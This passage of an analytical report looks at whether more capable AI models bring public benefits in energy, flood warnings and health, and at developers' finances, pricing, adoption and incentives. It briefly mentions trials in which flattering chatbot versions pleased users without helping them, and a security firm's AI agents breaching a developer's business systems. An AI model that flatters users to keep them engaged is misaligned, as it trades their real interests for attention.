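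There is less evidence on permits. Applications for power lines and wind farms involve long technical documents, which general-purpose models could help to draft and check. The gain might disappear if making applications easier to prepare only lengthened the queue. In Texas, large electricity users, most of them data centres, were waiting for 63 GW of grid connections in December 2024 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW, so many of these projects will never be built. AI would help more by letting grid operators assess applications faster, especially if it also helped them identify the speculative ones.

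Researchers could test the value of better models directly. They could randomly give engineering teams at similar factories an older or a newer model, ask them to install energy-saving controls, and compare the factories' meter readings a year later. They would need to adjust the readings for output, since a factory that produces more also uses more energy.

### Grid connections, money and time

A cleaner energy system needs equipment that no model can supply. According to the IEA, a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, while transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. Data centres need much of the same equipment, so AI's expansion can delay clean-energy projects even when the data centres buy renewable power.

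AI can ease some of these shortages. The 175 GW of extra transmission capacity would come from existing lines, so grid operators wouldn't have to wait for new ones. But they would still have to install sensors, trust the software and get permission to run the lines closer to their limits. Less than half of the world's energy demand is in places with policies to encourage the use of AI in energy.

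Clean-energy investment is low where it could do the most good. Stern and colleagues report that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. They suggest that AI could help investors judge risk where information is scarce. That might lower borrowing costs if investors are overestimating the risk, but not if the risk is real, for example because a utility may fail to pay its bills.

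New inventions will probably arrive too late to affect the figures for 2035. The IEA found that technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took an average of more than 30 years to go from invention to the first commercial product, and another 20 to reach the mass market. If AI cut the first stage from 30 years to five, a technology invented in 2026 would go on sale in 2031 and reach the mass market around 2051, unless AI also sped up the second stage. AI might do that by helping factories find faults and improve production, but the factories would still have to be built.

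So far, energy companies have made limited use of AI for invention. About 1% of energy patents mention it, and 2.3% of energy start-ups have a product or service built around AI, compared with 7% of life sciences start-ups.

Government policy and energy prices can change emissions much faster than a new invention can. Evans (2026), summarising the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* for Carbon Brief, reports that disruption to energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz is speeding up the switch to electricity. Global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, though the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. If emissions fall over the next few years, that alone will not show that AI helped. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar companies or regions that use AI to different degrees.

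### Forecasts and warnings

AI can also reduce the damage from climate change without reducing emissions. Floods cause about $50 billion of damage a year and threaten 1.5 billion people. Google's FloodHub uses machine learning to forecast floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, according to Stern and colleagues. IceNet, developed by the British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute, predicts sea ice more accurately than a leading physics-based system.

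A forecast protects people only if the warning reaches them and they can act on it. If a system predicts 80% of floods, its warnings reach 60% of the people in danger, and half of those warned can get to safety, it protects 24% of the people at risk. Predicting 90% of floods would raise this to 27%. Still predicting 80% but warning 90% of the people in danger would raise it to 36%.

As with energy, a better general-purpose model may help most with the steps around the specialised model. It could turn a flood map into clear instructions in a local language, or answer questions about which road is still open, if it has reliable information. But it would not help people without a phone signal or somewhere safe to go. To measure the benefit, researchers could introduce the new warnings in some districts before others and compare deaths and losses after floods of similar severity.

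## Whether developers and adopters have reason to pursue these benefits

Someone has to pay for flood warnings, tutoring and energy-saving controls, and the people who would benefit most from them often have little money and no say in what companies build. The UK government paper of 2023 predicted that the benefits models bring their owners would drive development and adoption. Testing that prediction requires finding out who earns money from better models, and from which uses.

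### What the leading developers earn and spend

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing quickly, but neither made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

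| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, sought in a funding round | $1.5 trillion, at its November share sale |

Anthropic's revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. It made a loss, but would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

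Both companies are spending on the assumption that this growth will continue. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI will spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

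Expected profits are therefore driving development, as the UK paper predicted. But whether these commitments are sound depends on the demand forecasts behind them. The paper listed slower adoption than expected as one reason the current approach to development could falter.

### How long a lead in capability lasts

The developer of the best model can charge more for it and attract customers who have difficult work, but only until a rival catches up. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

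Prices fall quickly once a rival catches up. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares models, found that near-frontier performance had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, cost 20% less per token, the small piece of text by which developers charge.

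Open-weight models add to the pressure, because any company can run them and compete on price. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. But by late October, the best open-weight model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' newly revised index, compared with 59 for the best closed model. Either open-weight models had fallen further behind since May, or the revised tests revealed weaknesses that Epoch AI's index did not.

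Even so, developers that lose the lead have so far kept their customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that customers stay because they have built Claude Code into their software and compliance systems. It estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears within 6 to 12 months, while the cost of switching remains. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead describes a worry that open models will become good enough to turn AI into a commodity with thin profit margins.

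What customers pay for also influences which abilities improve. Anthropic earns much of its money from programming, one of the fields in which capability has risen fastest. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That is a small part of OpenAI's income, but companies earn more from advertising when people spend more time with a chatbot. In the trials on loneliness and flattery, the versions people liked best did not benefit them more than the other versions did.

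### How much of the benefit innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society. He studied American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Innovators at first kept about 7% of the benefit as extra profit, and this share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. If the benefit itself continues at the same level indefinitely, the innovator's share of its total value is

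share kept = a × r / (r + d)

where a is the share kept at first, d is the yearly rate at which it shrinks, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. With a discount rate of 9%, the result is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%.

AI developers may keep less, since rivals catch up in months. If an advantage lasts four months on average, d is 300% a year and the share falls to 0.2%. To keep 2.2%, a developer would have to capture about three quarters of the benefit at first. A company whose customers stay when a rival overtakes it would keep more than this calculation implies, which is why developers try so hard to retain customers.

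Nordhaus's estimate averages over many industries and half a century, so it can't show what share of the value AI developers keep, but it does show that private and public gains can be very different. An innovator who keeps 2% of the value will turn down many projects worth far more to society than they cost.

Competition can also push spending too high. Suppose two developers are working on equally good models, and whoever finishes first will earn $5 billion before the other catches up. Each has reason to spend billions to finish a month earlier, even though society would gain only one extra month of use. They may therefore spend too much on finishing first and too little on uses that bring in no money.

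### Choosing between the best model and a cheaper one

A firm that buys AI has to decide whether the best model is worth its price. If someone corrects every failure, the average cost of a job is

cost per job = price of running the model + chance of failure × cost of a failure

The table uses late October 2026 prices and scores from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. It assumes that a model's chance of success on the firm's own work equals its index score, so a score of 59 means success 59% of the time. A firm would need to test this assumption on its own jobs.

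| Model | Index score | Price per task | Cost per job if a failure costs $2 | If it costs $40 | If it costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $7.76 | $8.58 | $24.16 | $171.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, highest setting | 55 | $1.27 | $2.17 | $19.27 | $181.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, open-weight | 32 | $0.60 | $1.96 | $27.80 | $272.60 |

The cheapest model makes the most sense for work such as sorting emails, where a mistake costs a couple of dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol becomes cheaper overall once a failure costs about $3, and Gemini does once a failure costs about $162. The best model is therefore worth buying mainly for work where mistakes are expensive, such as a legal opinion or a complicated software change.

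Firms can also combine models. GitHub's Copilot Fusion divides programming work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it scores two points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code and costs half as much per task.

Most firms may thus gain little from an advance at the frontier until a cheaper model reaches the same level, which has often taken only a few months. A study that compares firms just before and after the release of an expensive new model could miss this delayed gain.

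Falling token prices do not guarantee smaller bills, because newer models may use more tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, quotes Artificial Analysis as measuring $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had cost $12.99 at its highest setting. If the tasks were the same, Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much to run even though its tokens were 20% cheaper, but it also scored 16 points higher.

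Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that companies were reconsidering their spending on AI and looking at cheaper models. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, so the story needs confirmation.

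Many American firms have adopted Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

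A firm that follows the formula above would also have to consider the cost of replacing a model that the government later restricts. Closed models carry a similar risk. In June, for example, the export-control order cut off developers' access to Fable 5. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers at least keeps a working copy.

### How many firms use AI and profit from it

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

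*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers about the specific tasks in their jobs. It calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because people in many occupations use AI, but in most occupations fewer than half of workers do. Since workers doing similar jobs can buy the same models, capability alone can't explain why only some of them use AI.

Clerical workers use AI less than ratings of its capabilities would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest this may be because these workers have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and privacy. People in jobs with more independence use it more than the ratings would predict, perhaps because they face fewer obstacles and have more reason to increase their output. A clerk who finishes early may just get more work, while a self-employed consultant can take on another client.

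Profits have responded to better models more slowly than use has. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, even though models had improved greatly. This is evidence against the idea that better models quickly make AI profitable for more companies. It does not rule out larger gains among companies that already profited, because the survey question counts a 1% gain the same as a 20% gain. Competition may also force firms to pass savings on to customers, which would leave profits flat even as the public benefits.

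### Where the incentives are weak

Developers have the least reason to pursue a benefit when the recipients can't pay for it, or when nobody can charge them. A course of AI tutoring sold to ten million pupils at about 80 cents each would bring in about $8 million, roughly what Anthropic earned every hour in the third quarter. A company can lose interest in such a market even if the pupils learn a great deal.

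Public goods are also hard to profit from, because anyone can use a published flood forecast or protein structure without paying. The same is true of evidence about what works. A trial would need 100,000 patients to detect an effect on deaths in clinics like those in Kenya. At $0.04 per patient, running the model for all of them would earn the developer only $4,000, far less than the trial would cost.

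A health care provider can lose money by adopting a useful tool. Suppose a clinic receives $50 for each visit, and an AI system that helps patients manage their blood pressure prevents 1,000 visits a year. The clinic loses $50,000 of income a year and also has to pay for the system. The patients and their insurer benefit, but they don't decide whether the clinic buys it. Schools rarely lose money when pupils learn more, but they seldom receive extra money either, so a supplier may find it easier to sell them a tool that saves teachers time than one that improves learning.

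One remedy is to pay for results. In December 2025, the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, announced a ten-year test called ACCESS. It ties payments for technology-supported care to measured improvements, such as lower blood pressure. A clinic or company in the scheme can then profit from improving a patient's health without needing another visit. This is harder in education, because paying for higher test scores rewards coaching for the test as well as lasting learning.

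Governments and foundations have also promised to buy products that did not yet exist. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder describe a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Three vaccines followed, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of these vaccines would probably have reached poor countries anyway, so not all of those lives were saved because of the commitment. Funders could similarly promise a fixed sum for each pupil who passes an independent reading test a year after using an AI tutor, whichever model the tutor runs on.

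AI developers and their donors have pledged money too. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. That is less than OpenAI's expected cash burn for seven months of 2026, and the foundation's wealth depends largely on the value of OpenAI itself. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding and technical support for Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The number of clinics will measure the project's reach but not its effect on patients' health.

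Projects that developers have already supported give a better idea of what such money can achieve. Google DeepMind's free protein structures changed what biologists study, and Google's trial in Sierra Leone found a gain in mathematics. The first project relied on a specialised model and the second on teachers, so they do not show that funding a more capable general-purpose model would do as much good.

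Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. This structure allows the directors to accept lower profits for a public benefit, but the prospectus does not require them to give up any particular amount.

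### Safety failures and public distrust

The UK paper predicted that wider adoption would require models that are more robust, reliable and secure, and easier to explain. A rare failure can outweigh many small savings. Suppose an agent saves a firm $20 per job, but in one job in 10,000 it makes an error that loses $300,000, such as sending a payment to a criminal. These errors lose the firm an average of $30 per job, so it is better off without the agent. If a better model made such errors in only one job in 30,000, the average loss would fall to $10 per job and the agent would be worth using.

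The firm would struggle to tell which of these agents it had. It would need about 30,000 jobs without a serious error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000. Cautious firms may therefore keep waiting long after a model has become safe enough. Bick and colleagues found little AI use in some jobs that involve care or safety, and suggest that liability may be one reason.

Security failures affect adoption too, because firms have to trust developers with confidential information. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not their conversations with Claude. An accident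 at one developer may make customers wary of every developer. Since each developer bears only part of the resulting losses, it may spend too little on preventing accidents.

People may use AI even if they distrust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which about 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. People may accept a chatbot's help with an email and still object when a hospital or a court relies on one. Distrust could therefore hold back AI most in public services, where people hope for some of its largest benefits. Distrust also has advantages, because wary users are more likely to catch a model's mistakes.

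### How far to discount developers' claims

The UK government paper observed that many experts who expected very powerful AI in the near future had a commercial interest in it. Companies need investors to believe in their models, and need users, whose data help improve those models. The paper considered these incentives highly likely to influence what people in the industry say.

OpenAI's finances show how wrong optimistic figures can be. Its expected cash burn for 2026 is about 80% higher than it had forecast. In October, it reported annualised revenue (the latest pace of sales extended over a year) of about $50 billion. Landymore reports that this was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the difference to how revenue was counted. Even if that is right, anyone who relied on the earlier figure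 would have overestimated sales by 40%.

OpenAI now expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. But its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If it starts 2027 at that level, revenue will have to grow by about 11% every month to reach the forecast, after two months without growth.

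Developers have a commercial interest in reporting benefits, but their claims can still be true, and they publish much of the best data. A reader can weigh a favourable result by asking how likely it would have been if the benefit did not exist. Suppose a company that chooses its own tests would publish a good result 90% of the time if its product worked and 60% of the time if it did not. After seeing a good result, a reader who began with even odds should be 60% confident that the product works (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60)). If an independent trial with a fixed plan would find a benefit 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is not, a good result should raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to 94%.

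By this reasoning, the size of the discount depends on how easily the developer could have produced the result anyway. A proof that a computer has checked needs almost no discount, whoever paid for it. The accounts in Anthropic's prospectus need less than a revenue figure that an unnamed source gives a reporter, because the law penalises false statements to investors. Developers' forecasts of growth or scientific breakthroughs need the most, since nobody can check them yet. Results on intermediate measures, such as the drop in clinicians' errors at the Kenyan clinics, need a discount in between.
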